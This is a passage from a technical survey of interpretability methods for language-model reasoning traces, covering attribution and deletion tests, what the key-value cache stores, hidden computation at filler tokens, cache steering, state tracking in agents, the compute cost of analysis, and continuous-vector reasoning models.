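Liang and colleagues tested recall on six "needle in a haystack" tasks, in which the model must find several numbers hidden among unrelated essays. With Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace placed 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points more of the relevant tokens in its top tenth than FlashTrace did with three hops. Pan and colleagues' own one-hop results for FlashTrace are slightly better on five of the six tasks, and DeltaTrace's margin over those would be about 5 to 22 points.

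### Tracing through an agent's conversation

In a conversation with an AI agent, the intermediate steps are often whole turns. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The claim depends on an earlier turn in which the agent judged the customer eligible, based on the customer's health reason and an insurance record it had found using the customer's ID. But a single attribution pass gave its highest score to the message confirming the cancellation, which contains no information about eligibility.

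Tokengeist scores all the turns before the claim and keeps the top three. It then repeats the process for any of those three that the agent wrote. It stops at turns from the user or the system. When it reaches a tool's output, it moves to the turn in which the agent called that tool. Any attribution method can supply the scores.

The researchers compared the results with annotated dependencies for 3,970 passages. They measured source recall, the proportion of original sources that a method reaches. On conversations from TauBench, a set of airline and retail customer-service tasks, recursion raised source recall from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models and two attention-based scorers. The number of steps seems to matter more than distance. Among sources within four turns of the claim, a single pass with average attention found 59% of those one step away but only 21% of those two or three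 steps away.

With average attention, a score that rewards recall and penalizes irrelevant turns rose from about 22 to 69, which suggests that the recursion is selective. High recall alone would not show this, because a method that keeps going until it reaches a user turn will naturally find more user turns.

It is less clear whether the graphs describe what happened inside a model. A scorer that compares only the wording of turns, without using activations, also improved, from 40% to 77% source recall, though it was much worse at recovering the links between turns. Language models produced the reference annotations, and people reviewed a sample and settled some disagreements. GPT-4.1 wrote the TauBench conversations, but the attention scores came from smaller open models. When Tang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B regenerate the agent's turns and then trace its own text, source recall still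 rose from 31% to 89%, though only on the 398 passages whose dependencies survived the rewriting.

### What deletion tests measure

Mathematics problems have no list of correct tokens to compare with, so researchers usually rely on deletion tests. Pan and colleagues mask the highest-scoring prompt tokens in 20 steps of 5% each. After each step, they measure how likely the original response still is, with $f_k$ as the result at step $k$. The RISE score is the average:

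$$\text{RISE} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} f_k$$

A good ranking should make the response unlikely early, so a lower score is better. For example, a ranking that gives 0.3, 0.1 and 0 in a three-step test scores 0.13, and one that gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0 scores 0.50. A second measure, MAS, adds a penalty when the size of the attribution scores doesn't match the size of the drops.

On MATH, DeltaTrace scored 0.232 and FlashTrace 0.349, while five other methods scored between 0.354 and 0.388. On the needle tasks, where the right tokens are known, the deletion test sometimes contradicts recall. The table lists FlashTrace's result first and DeltaTrace's second.

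| Needle task | Recall (higher is better) | RISE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 keys | 46.3% / 67.2% | 0.068 / 0.072 |
| 4 keys | 39.6% / 47.2% | 0.113 / 0.145 |
| 8 keys | 7.7% / 13.6% | 0.352 / 0.429 |
| 2 values of one key | 53.5% / 77.8% | 0.069 / 0.060 |
| 4 values of one key | 49.4% / 56.8% | 0.070 / 0.059 |
| 8 values of one key | 19.5% / 25.2% | 0.183 / 0.116 |

In all three tasks with several keys, DeltaTrace found more of the relevant tokens than FlashTrace but did worse on RISE. FlashTrace used three hops for recall and one for RISE, which may explain a little of the disagreement between the two metrics. Another possible explanation is that the model depends on tokens outside the annotated evidence, such as the keys named in the question.

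The number of hops also barely affects the deletion score. On MorehopQA, a set of questions that require several facts, FlashTrace scored 0.127 with no recursion, 0.128 with one hop and 0.133 with three. These figures don't support Pan and colleagues' claim that recursion significantly improves faithfulness. A much slower version that traces every reasoning token separately scored 0.116. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* found a consistent benefit from summing paths, with better deletion scores in all 80 comparisons reported for its main experiments and average improvements of 11% and 16%.

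The response may be weak partly because the test keeps the reasoning in place. In the three-token chain, masking the number in the question leaves the intermediate result in the text, so the model can still copy the answer from it. The probability falls mainly where the model first writes the intermediate result, which the question influences directly. A ranking can therefore score well on the full response without tracing any path to the answer.

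The test favours DeltaTrace in particular. Liang and colleagues mask tokens with the same end-of-text token in the method and in the test, and both use the log-probability of the full response, whereas FlashTrace starts from the answer alone. Some of DeltaTrace's lead on MATH may come from this similarity between method and test.

Masking also produces prompts that a model has rarely, if ever, seen, such as a question with half its words replaced by end-of-text tokens. A sharp drop may therefore mean that the masked words held evidence or that the prompt no longer made sense. ReAGent, an older attribution method, avoids this problem by substituting words that another language model predicts. None of these deletion tests does this, so we don't know whether methods would rank the same with more natural replacements.

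Even with natural replacements, a deletion test would measure only how likely the model is to repeat one particular text. If masking a hint makes the original response a thousand times less likely, the model might still reach the same answer by another route, or it might give a different answer. The test result would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to let the model write new traces, as when measuring counterfactual importance.

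## What the key-value cache carries forward

When a model processes a token, it can access earlier tokens only through the keys and values stored for them in the key-value cache. Attribution methods can show which earlier tokens influenced a later one, but not what their stored vectors contain.

### Two channels between steps

Two things pass from one step of generation to the next: the sampled token and the cache. Llama-3.1-8B, the base of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a sampled token carries at most $\log_2 128{,}256 \approx 17$ bits. The model has 32 layers with eight key-value heads each, and every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers. At 16-bit precision, a number takes two bytes, so each token adds

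$$32 \times 8 \times 2 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes}$$

to the cache. That is about 131 kilobytes, or 62,000 times the capacity of the token itself. After 10,000 tokens, the cache takes up about 1.3 gigabytes. These figures are capacities, and the model may use only a small part of the space.

Only the generated token can carry a result back to the bottom layer. The cache can spread a computation over many positions, but only layer 20 can read a layer 20 key or value at later positions.

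### What the text determines

Like other activations, the cache depends only on the text and the weights, so a teacher-forced pass can rebuild it. If someone asks a model to choose a secret number and write only dots, the model can't keep a random choice in its cache, because the same prompt and dots always produce the same cache.

Text can determine a result without showing it. For example, "7,919 × 6,841" determines a product, but a reader still has to do the multiplication to find it. Similarly, the cache entry at a comma might contain an intermediate result or a guess at the answer that the text doesn't show, so a researcher has to examine the activations.

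A rebuilt cache also matches the original exactly only if the arithmetic is exact. Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, tested this with a 14-billion-parameter model that writes three separate lines of reasoning, merges them and answers. On 200 science questions, Lorup stopped the model just before the merge, after 1,025 to 5,080 tokens. The model then continued once from its original cache and once from a cache rebuilt in a single parallel pass, always choosing the most likely token. At 16-bit precision, the two continuations differed on 166 of the 200 questions, and 20 of the answers changed between right and wrong. At 32-bit precision, none differed on the same texts. The 16-bit differences probably arose because a parallel pass rounds slightly differently, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses.

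Lorup then swapped whole caches between the two versions. All 24 continuations that had differed now followed the cache they received, as did all 43 on a later version of the model. Rebuilding the cache one token at a time reproduced the original exactly in all 12 tests.

This matters little for most of the methods above, since overall accuracy differed by only one point and rollouts are random anyway. But a researcher who wants to explain why a model wrote one exact sequence should save the original cache or rebuild it token by token.

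### Computing over a row of dots

Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked for hidden results at positions where the text has no relevant content. They gave short questions to two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, without letting them write out any reasoning. They put filler tokens, such as dots or numbers counting up from one, between the question and the answer. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gains were smaller on sums of two facts, such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. Filler before the question didn't help, as one would expect, because those positions can't attend to the question that follows.

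The researchers then applied the logit lens to the dots. For tungsten and carbon, it would typically show 74 at the early dots, 6 at later ones, and the sum, 80, in the last layers just before the answer. When a model got such a question wrong, the two facts were usually still decodable but the sum was missing.

To decode values without knowing them in advance, Brauer and colleagues combined the lens's scores over all the dots and gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to a language model. It named the hidden values in 82–94% of the questions that the models had answered correctly, but it inferred some of them from context. For DeepSeek V3's two-fact sums, it still succeeded 39% of the time after the researchers replaced the true values in the list with random numbers, compared with 82% before. The list also contained element names, which identify the atomic numbers.

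To test whether the models use these values, the researchers made 409 pairs of equation systems with the same arithmetic but a different value for one intermediate variable. They then copied the cached keys and values at 100 dots from one run, the donor, into the other. The answer changed in 34.7% of pairs and became the donor's in 6.4%. Most of the changes could be damage from the copying, but the donor's answer also rose from about 236th to 15th place among the possible next tokens, which damage alone wouldn't explain. The original question remained unchanged in the context, which may be why almost two thirds of the answers stayed the same.

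The location of a value also mattered. For the first fact in a two-fact sum, transplanting all 53 filler positions moved the donor's answer up 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where that fact was often decodable moved it up 65 places, and transplanting the other 41 moved it up 12.

Dots give a model more positions but no extra depth, so even 100 dots don't allow a longer chain of dependent steps than one pass through the layers does. In the systems of equations, the intermediate values appeared at the dots in the same layer order as in a single pass without filler. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler therefore can't replace a long trace in which each step needs the previous one.

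Filler also helped the study's one reasoning model, Kimi K2.5, when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning, raising its score on the equations from 31% to 46%. But all of these tasks are short, and it is still unknown how much similar work a reasoning model does while writing the ordinary words of a long trace.

### Stored values and addresses

A cache can also contain a value that the model hardly uses. Suppose a program sets a = 14 and b = 18, then runs a = b + 1. The cache entries for the last line might contain the result, 19, or they might only direct later tokens to b.

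Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by copying the keys and values of that line from a donor run. The donor had the same four numbers, but its last line was a = c + 1. The model answered 21 in 64% of cases with the donor's entries and in under 1% without them. When the researchers also hid the line that sets c, the model stopped giving 21, because the copied entries had made it look up c.

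In another test, the donor had a different value for b, and the researchers hid all four lines that set values. The model gave the donor's answer in 12% of cases. Wu and Shomali trained a small add-on that changes how the model reads the cache when it answers, but not what it writes there. With this add-on, the model gave the donor's answer in 47–51% of cases. The information came from a single token, the name b, mostly in layers 12 to 15.

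So the cache contained the value of b, but the unmodified model used that entry mainly as an address. The add-on, like a probe, may do some of the computation itself. It was trained on values between 10 and 25, and was right only 3–17% of the time on values from 30 to 45. The prompts were also only a few lines long.

Keys determine how strongly later tokens attend to a position, and values determine what those tokens receive from it. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) measured the two separately in a small case study. Asked for an integer from 1 to 30, Qwen3-4B answered 17. When the researchers increased the activation of one neuron just before the answer, the model answered 15. Both numbers start with the digit 1, and the researchers removed the edit before the model processed that digit, so the edit could only affect the second digit through the cache.

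They then swapped parts of the cache between the edited and unedited runs. Swapping the values in two late layers produced about 54% of the edit's effect on the choice between 7 and 5, while swapping the keys produced about 14%. The result is very narrow. Huang and Liu chose this prompt because it was the only one of 18 where an edit had changed the preferred answer. Before the edit, the model was already split about 60 to 40 between 17 and 15. On a second prompt, the same neuron still influenced the probabilities, but the answer stayed at 17. *SCIT* (2026) reports a sharper contrast in models that reason in continuous vectors, which a later section covers. Copying values at the last step transferred an arithmetic result, but copying keys did not.

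*Beyond Speedup* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) judges answers using features from the cache, which the model already computes during generation. The method averages the cached vectors over layers and measures how much the average changes from token to token. On MATH with Qwen2-7B, an ordinary model, it reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.77 for a similar method that uses the residual stream. The paper also reports 0.12 for a score based on the model's token probabilities, which is so far below chance that reversing the score would give 0.88, better than the cache features. With Llama-3.1-8B, the cache features scored only 0.64.

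### One edit for a whole response

Ordinary steering adds a vector at every new token. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, edit the cache just once. They build pairs of prompts with worked examples, one version with reasoning steps and the other with answers only. The average differences between the keys and between the values at the last prompt token become two steering vectors for each layer, $S^k$ and $S^v$. After the model has processed a new prompt, they change the entry at the same position in every layer:

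$$K^* = K + c^k S^k, \qquad V^* = V + c^v S^v.$$

The constants $c^k$ and $c^v$ set the strength of the edit. Every later token can attend to the edited entry, so one change can affect the whole response.

Belitsky and colleagues argue that editing a cache entry avoids the build-up seen with ordinary steering, since no later layer processes the edited entry again. This is only partly true, because tokens that attend to the entry produce their own cache entries, which can pass the effect on.

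The gains in accuracy were modest. Averaged over six ordinary models of up to 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 59.9% to 62.6% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On GSM8K it stayed at 49.1%, while a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 50.9%. These tasks are short, and in a trace of 10,000 tokens the edited entry would compete for attention with thousands of others, so its effect might weaken.

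### How many entries a model needs

Engineers often delete cache entries during generation to save memory, which also gives a rough test of how much stored state a model needs. *Hold Onto That Thought* (Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2025) compared several deletion methods with limits of 128 to 512 stored tokens. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. H2O keeps recent tokens and those that have received the most attention so far. SnapKV chooses tokens by the attention they get from the latest part of the text, and the researchers extended it to repeat this choice every 128 tokens. The table gives percentage accuracy for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

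| Method | GSM8K, 128 tokens | GSM8K, 512 tokens | MATH-500, 128 tokens | MATH-500, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended SnapKV | 72 | 72 | 42 | 41 |
| H2O | 37 | 61 | 20 | 36 |
| StreamingLLM | 6 | 56 | 3 | 29 |

With the full cache, the model scored 70% on GSM8K and 46% on MATH-500. Extended SnapKV nearly matched these scores with the cache limited to 128 tokens, which take up about 17 megabytes in this model. StreamingLLM almost always failed with the same limit, so which entries the cache keeps matters a great deal. Extended SnapKV's success is consistent with the receiver heads described earlier, through which later text attends to a few earlier sentences.

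The full-cache scores are suspiciously low, however, since Venhoff and colleagues measured about 94% for the same model on both benchmarks. A limit on output length probably cut off many traces. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about the longest ones. Strict cache limits also sometimes made traces longer, perhaps because the model had to work out lost results again.

Deleting an entry doesn't necessarily delete its information. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) studied a cache that keeps only a window of recent tokens. Even after the tokens containing a code had left the window, a model could still use the code, because later entries had picked up the information. The 128 entries that SnapKV keeps may therefore contain results from thousands of deleted tokens, and counting entries doesn't show how much of the trace the model still depends on.

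### Keeping track of a changing state

Many computations involve something that changes, such as the value of a variable. A model could keep the current value in its cache or work it out from the text when needed.

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Dai and Fan found a usable state in the activations of models that were counting identical items. They replaced the activations at the last 8 to 12 items with those from a sequence of a different length, then added more items. gpt-oss-20b continued from the other sequence's count in 10 of 13 cases, and two other models did so in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18 cases. In Gemma 4 26B, the same kind of edit to a history of swapped objects shifted the model's answers about where the objects were. But when the model reasoned before answering, it went back over the written history and undid the edit in 38 of 39 cases.

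Rereading works only if the text is a good record. When a model counts identical items, for example, it can't later match a note such as "40 so far" to a particular item. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the models used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in how far they could count was zero.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested state tracking in an agent that manages files and must not move locked ones. Occasional messages announce that a file's lock has been switched, without giving its new status. Over episodes of eight turns, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it acted without reasoning. When it reasoned before each command, the rate was 1.4–2.3%, whether or not its earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. Removing that text also removes its cache entries,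 so the model did not need either one to keep the rate this low. But in episodes of sixteen turns, keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

Old notes could also mislead the model. In 75 cases, a note correctly stated that a file was unlocked, but a later event locked it. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 31 of these cases, compared with 10 when the researchers removed its notes.

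Mouseli and Moayedi also asked the model directly whether each file was locked. If the status hadn't changed since the text last stated it, the answers had an AUROC of 0.99 without any reasoning. After an odd number of switches, the AUROC was 0.28, which is below chance because the model favoured the old status. Letting the model reason first raised the AUROC to 0.77. Linear probes also did poorly on the switched files. The cache therefore seems to hold the last stated status rather than the current one, although Wu and Shomali's experiment showed that a value can be present without the model reading it.

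Replacing Qwen3-8B's reasoning with dots didn't help with this task. On a set of saved histories, the model broke the rule in 49% of attempts without reasoning, 47% with as many dots as its reasoning had tokens, and 6% with its own reasoning. The content of the reasoning also affected the action. When the researchers supplied reasoning written for a version of the history in which the file was unlocked, the model moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, but it never did so with its own reasoning.

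### Words whose representation changes during a trace

Most of these state-tracking tests involve short prompts or a few turns. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) studies much longer traces, in which QwQ-32B worked on puzzles about stacking blocks. The puzzles have four actions, such as picking up a block, which the researchers renamed with unrelated words, so that "attack" might mean "pick up". QwQ-32B solved 96% of the puzzles with the original names and 35% with one set of substitute names. When it solved a renamed puzzle, it typically used 15,000 to 20,000 tokens.

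Every 200 tokens, the researchers averaged the activations at recent mentions of each action and subtracted the mean over all actions. As the reasoning went on, the vectors for the same action under different names became more similar. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens.

The word "attack" is the same input each time, so any change in its representation must come from earlier positions, through the cache. The old entries don't change, but the model produces a different vector for each new mention because it can attend to what it has already computed about the action.

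To test whether these representations help, Kharlapenko and colleagues took vectors $v$ from late in successful traces and added them early in new ones. Between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, they replaced the activation $h$ at each action word with

$$h' = \tfrac{2}{3}h + \tfrac{1}{3}v,$$

rescaled to the original length. Accuracy rose by up to ten points for some sets of names, but the average gain was smaller. Vectors averaged over all the sets helped more than vectors from one set. In the early layers, even random vectors helped, perhaps because they weakened the misleading ordinary meaning of the word. From layer 20 onwards, the real vectors did better than random ones.

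When the researchers ran QwQ's traces through its base model, the representations changed in nearly the same way. The base model therefore seems to have had this ability already, and reasoning training produced a model that writes enough text to use it.

The study covers one model and one kind of puzzle. The similarity levelled off around when QwQ-32B typically stopped examining single actions and started combining them into plans, so some of it could come from the words appearing in similar kinds of sentences. Comparing mentions of the words in matched sentences would help test this.

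## What it costs to analyse a long generation

Researchers can store and trace nearly everything for a prompt of 20 tokens, but for a long trace they have to decide what to leave out. How much they leave out depends on the tool. For their long block-stacking traces, for example, Kharlapenko and colleagues kept only averaged activations at a few words.

### A budget for one trace

The figures below are estimates for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (48 layers of 40 attention heads, with a residual stream of 5,120 numbers) and the average 4,208-token trace of Bogdan and colleagues, at two bytes per number. Saving the residual stream after every layer takes

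$$48 \times 4{,}208 \times 5{,}120 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 2.1 \text{ gigabytes},$$

and saving every attention weight takes

$$48 \times 40 \times 4{,}208^2 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 68 \text{ gigabytes}.$$

The length of the text is squared in the second formula, so the gap widens quickly.

| Estimated cost | Grows with | 4,208 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, all layers | length | 2.1 GB | 49 GB |
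| Linear probe, one layer | length | 22 million multiplications | 512 million |
| Sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, one layer | length | 1.4 trillion multiplications | 34 trillion |
| Attention weights, all heads | length squared | 68 GB | 38 TB |

A probe takes almost no compute once the activations are available. Encoding one token with the autoencoder takes about 336 million multiplications, roughly 2% of what the model needs for a token. Running an autoencoder at all 48 layers therefore takes about as much compute as running the model.

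A researcher can avoid storing the full 68 gigabytes. Nearly half of the weights are zeros, because no token attends to a later one, and a researcher can process one head at a time (35 megabytes) and keep only a summary. Averaging the weights by sentence, as Bogdan and colleagues did, leaves about 80 megabytes in total. At 100,000 tokens, however, a single head's map takes 20 gigabytes, and this model has 1,920 heads. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) gives a total of 3.84 terabytes for Gemma 3 4B at that length, but multiplying the paper's own inputs (34 layers, 8 heads and 20 gigabytes per map) gives 5.44 terabytes.

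### Pruning attention with Stream

Stream looks for the strongest attention links without computing all the others. Rosser and colleagues adapted it from a method for making long-context models faster. For each head, it works as follows:

1. Cut the text into blocks of 32 tokens, about the length of a sentence. A trace of 4,208 tokens gives 132 blocks.
2. For each block, divide the text it can attend to into $k$ equal stretches.
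3. Halve every stretch. Score each half by the strongest match between any query in the current block and any key in the *first* block of that half.
4. Keep the $k$ best halves and repeat step 3 until each one is a single block. Discard all other links.

The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the length, so the total time is nearly linear. With $k = 2$, Stream keeps 263 of the 8,778 possible pairs of blocks in the 132-block trace, removing 97% of them. It scores about 4,200 pairs to find these, which is a modest reduction. At 100,000 tokens, it would score about 150,000 pairs instead of 4.9 million.

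Rosser and colleagues choose the smallest $k$ at which the model, run with only the remaining links, still generates the same next two tokens. They leave the first three layers unpruned because attention there is denser. On traces of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, pruning removed 97–99% of the links. The peaks that mark heavily attended passages were still visible, and the pruned maps used 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than the full ones, partly because each entry represents a block of 1,024 links.

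Matching two tokens is an easy test to pass, however. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, a base model with no reasoning training had the same most likely token as its distilled version at 60.8% of positions. If positions were independent, the two models would agree on two tokens in a row 37% of the time, even though only one of them reasons at length. Rosser and colleagues found that a pruned model that passed the test usually reproduced the rest of the output too, which is somewhat reassuring. But the test checks only the most likely token at each position. A pruned model could lower the probability of "Wait" from 0.40 to 0.10 and still pass, and over thousands of sampled tokens that change would produce very different traces.

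The shortcut in step 3 can also miss important text. If a stretch contains 64 blocks and the decisive sentence is in the twentieth, Stream may discard the whole stretch after looking at its first block. A fixed $k$ also prunes a larger share of blocks near the end of a text, where there are more earlier blocks to choose from. In tests on hidden facts with Gemma 3 1B, retrieval failed for facts placed late in contexts of more than 8,000 tokens, even with fairly mild pruning. This is worrying for reasoning traces because the answer comes at the end.

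Stream leaves out the MLPs, and Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims about the surviving links. They also found that the heads with the most concentrated attention changed with text length, so a head chosen at 3,000 tokens may not be the right one to study at 10,000.

### How fast an attribution graph grows

An attribution graph needs a node for every active feature at every layer and token. For the "Wait" that Hu and colleagues traced after about 1,100 tokens, that gives

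$$28 \text{ layers} \times 1{,}100 \text{ tokens} \times 1.4 \text{ features} \approx 43{,}000 \text{ nodes}.$$

With 50 active features per layer and token, which is within the usual range for transcoders that approximate a whole MLP, the graph would have about 1.5 million feature nodes. It would usually also need an error node for each layer and token, which adds 30,800 more. Hu and colleagues avoided the error nodes by generating the text with the adapted model.

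Links grow faster. A feature can influence any feature in a later layer, at the same token or a later one, so with $k$ active features per layer and token the number of candidate links is

$$\frac{28 \times 27}{2} \times \frac{1{,}100 \times 1{,}101}{2} \times k^2.$$

With $k$ features per layer and token, the number of candidate links is about 450 million for $k = 1.4$ and 570 billion for $k = 50$. Doubling the text doubles the nodes and quadruples the links. At $k = 50$, the graph for the last token of the average trace in the 14B model would have 10 million nodes and 25 trillion candidate links. Analysing the adapters takes far less computation, but only because they leave out everything the base model could already do.

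Researchers don't compute all these links. The standard software needs one backward pass to find the links into each feature, so the time depends on how many features the researcher keeps. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* kept the 7,500 most influential, and building a graph took from a few seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter model to a minute or two for a 14-billion-parameter one. The whole study took about a day on one H200, a high-end GPU, but the paper recommends 3 terabytes of disk space for the features, transcoders and graphs.

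Those run times are for very short prompts, such as one ending "Someone who heals sick pets is". Keeping 7,500 features means 375 per token in a 20-token prompt, but only about seven per token, spread over 28 layers, in a 1,100-token text. The software keeps the most influential features, but many weak contributions can add up, as they did for the officer's cap in the picture. Keeping all 1.5 million features would take about 200 times as many backward passes, each over a text about 50 times as long. If the time grew in proportion, a graph that now takes a minute would take about a week.

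He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked within similar limits in *CodeCircuit*. They built a graph for each line of code written by Gemma 2 2B, kept at most 8,192 features, and skipped prompts of more than 550 characters, which is perhaps 140 tokens of English. They then classified each line using statistics of its graph, as Zhao and colleagues did for reasoning steps. The classifier's AUROC was 0.80 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and 0.68 for Java. None of the other methods they tried, which used output probabilities or activations, reached 0.60.

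The growth of the graphs may explain part of that result. GPT-4o labelled the lines under a rule that once a line violates the task, every later line counts as wrong too. Later lines are therefore labelled wrong more often. They also have more active features, because more text precedes them. The number of active features is one of the classifier's inputs, so the classifier could do fairly well by recognising late lines. Comparing lines at the same position would show how much of the score is independent of position. He and colleagues name the cost of building graphs as the method's main limitation.

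### The time it takes to read a graph

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers estimated that understanding the circuits for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort. If each graph took two hours, analysing one for each of the 144 sentences in an average trace would take 288 hours, or about seven working weeks. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that a graph from the end of a long trace is no harder to read than one from a short prompt.

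Most of this work is grouping features and deciding what each group does. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates both steps. It starts from individual neurons, so it needs no trained dictionary. For each neuron, it records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. A language model writes candidate descriptions of each group, a second model tries to predict the recorded numbers from each description alone, and the system keeps the description that gives the best predictions.

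One test used Llama 3.1 8B and questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For eight groups that people had already labelled, predictions from the automatic descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true input contributions and 0.81 with the output contributions. The human labels scored 0.78 and 0.65. The comparison favours the automatic descriptions because the system chose them by the same score, but they seem about as informative as the human ones.

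It is less clear that this would work on a trace. Researchers still choose the number of groups by hand. The system also averages each neuron's similarity to others over many related prompts, but a sentence in the middle of a trace occurs only once. Arora and colleagues also found that, beyond the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens become less and less sufficient to explain why a neuron is active in deeper layers. They measured this on passages of 128 tokens. In a trace of thousands of tokens, the relevant context could be much further back, and a description based on a short excerpt would miss it.

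*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the features of a trained dictionary in advance. The library runs millions of tokens through the model, saves the texts that activate each feature most, and has a language model write an explanation of the feature. A dictionary for a 1-billion-parameter model has about a million features to describe, but the descriptions can be reused in every later graph. The library also speeds up cross-layer transcoders by looking up only the active features instead of multiplying by the whole dictionary. It builds the graphs with existing software, so attention is still held fixed in them.

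With either system, researchers still need to test a graph by intervening on the model, and descriptions that take fewer resources to produce could make it easier to accept a plausible explanation without that test.

### What a GPU-day buys

Resampling needs no dictionary and no graph, but it needs a great deal of new text. A rollout that starts at a random sentence has to write about half a trace, on average. With 100 rollouts per sentence, the average trace needs

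$$144.2 \times 100 \times \frac{4{,}208}{2} \approx 30 \text{ million tokens},$$

as much text as 7,200 complete traces. One set of rollouts per sentence is enough, because those that start after one sentence also start before the next. The 20 traces in the original study would come to about 600 million tokens on this estimate, less whatever one saves by stopping once the answer has settled.

The number of tokens generated also grows with the square of the trace's length, since a trace twice as long has twice as many sentences and, on average, twice as much left to generate after each. At 100 rollouts per sentence, a 20,000-token trace would need nearly 700 million tokens. Using 10 rollouts cuts this by 90%, but raises the standard error on an even split from 5 percentage points to 16, which is too large to detect most of the effects described earlier.

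The table compares the methods given one day on one GPU, assuming that a teacher-forced pass over the average trace takes one second and that the GPU generates 2,000 tokens per second across many rollouts. Both figures are round guesses, so only large differences between methods are meaningful.

| Method | Estimated time | One GPU-day buys |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, or sparse autoencoder at one layer | 1 second per trace | 86,000 traces |
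| Sparse autoencoders at all 48 layers | 2 seconds per trace | 43,000 traces |
| Stream, including the search for $k$ | up to 14 seconds per trace | 6,000 traces |
| Deleting each of 154 units once (AttriCoT) | 154 seconds per trace | 560 traces |
| Resampling every sentence | 4.2 hours per trace | 6 traces |
| Attribution graph, at short-prompt speed | 1–2 minutes per token | 720–1,440 tokens |

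Graphs take the most time. Even if each graph took only as long as it does for a 20-token prompt, a day's work would cover at most a third of the tokens in an average trace. It is therefore sensible to run the fast methods on every trace, resample the few traces where the answer varies, and draw graphs only for single tokens that resampling has shown to matter. The risk is that results from the fast methods determine what the slower ones examine, and attention scores, for example, agree only loosely with resampling.

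The table leaves out preparation. A probe needs labels, and producing them by resampling can take far more compute than the probe itself. Dictionaries need training. Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, on 300 million tokens of web text. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 136 GPU-hours, about as much GPU time as resampling 32 traces under the assumptions above. The stored activations would have filled about 20 terabytes. Compression reduced this to around 4 terabytes, although the best compression ratio the paper reports, 3.6, would give 5.6. It also introduced a 12.5% error in the activations.

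This gets much worse in larger models, because each layer's features write separately to every later layer. By a rough count, the 1B model's dictionary has 20 billion parameters, and a dictionary with as many features per layer for the 48-layer model would have about 410 billion. If training time grew in proportion, training on the same 300 million tokens would take about 2,700 GPU-hours. Per-layer transcoders avoid most of this growth, but they produce larger and more repetitive graphs.

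A dictionary, unlike a set of rollouts, can be reused on any trace from the same model, so the compute needed to train one matters less once someone has released it. But the dictionary has to suit the traces. Hu and colleagues trained their adapters on about 380 million tokens of reasoning and left out every trace of 10,000 tokens or more. The adapted models' responses on AIME 2025 averaged more than 10,000 tokens, so some of their text came later in a trace than anything in the training data. This may be one reason they so often broke down into repetition on AIME 2025, although the problems were also harder.

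## Models that reason in continuous vectors

Most methods so far start from a written trace that a researcher can read, cut at a sentence or run through the model again. A few experimental models instead pass vectors from step to step and write only the answer. Some researchers have read intermediate results from these vectors. Others have swapped the vectors between questions and found that most answers stayed the same.

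### Three designs

An ordinary reasoning model takes each sampled token's embedding $E$ as its next input. Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, skips the sampling and feeds the last layer's vector $h_t$ straight back in:

$$\text{text: } x_{t+1} = E[\text{token drawn from } \text{softmax}(W_U h_t)], \qquad \text{Coconut: } x_{t+1} = h_t$$

A marker starts this latent phase, the model takes a fixed number of steps, and a second marker returns it to ordinary text for the answer. The versions that Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* take six steps. To train such a model, developers start with one that writes out its reasoning, then replace each written step with vectors, one step at a time.

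CODI works the same way, except that each vector goes through a small two-layer network before it re-enters the model. Its training has only one stage. The model learns to solve each problem both with written steps, as its own teacher, and with vectors, as the student. Leaving aside the weights on the terms, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{written steps}} + \text{loss}_{\text{answer after vectors}} + \|h_{\text{teacher}} - h_{\text{student}}\|_1,$$

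where the last term compares the two hidden states at the point where the answer begins. Nothing in the loss specifies what the six vectors themselves should contain.

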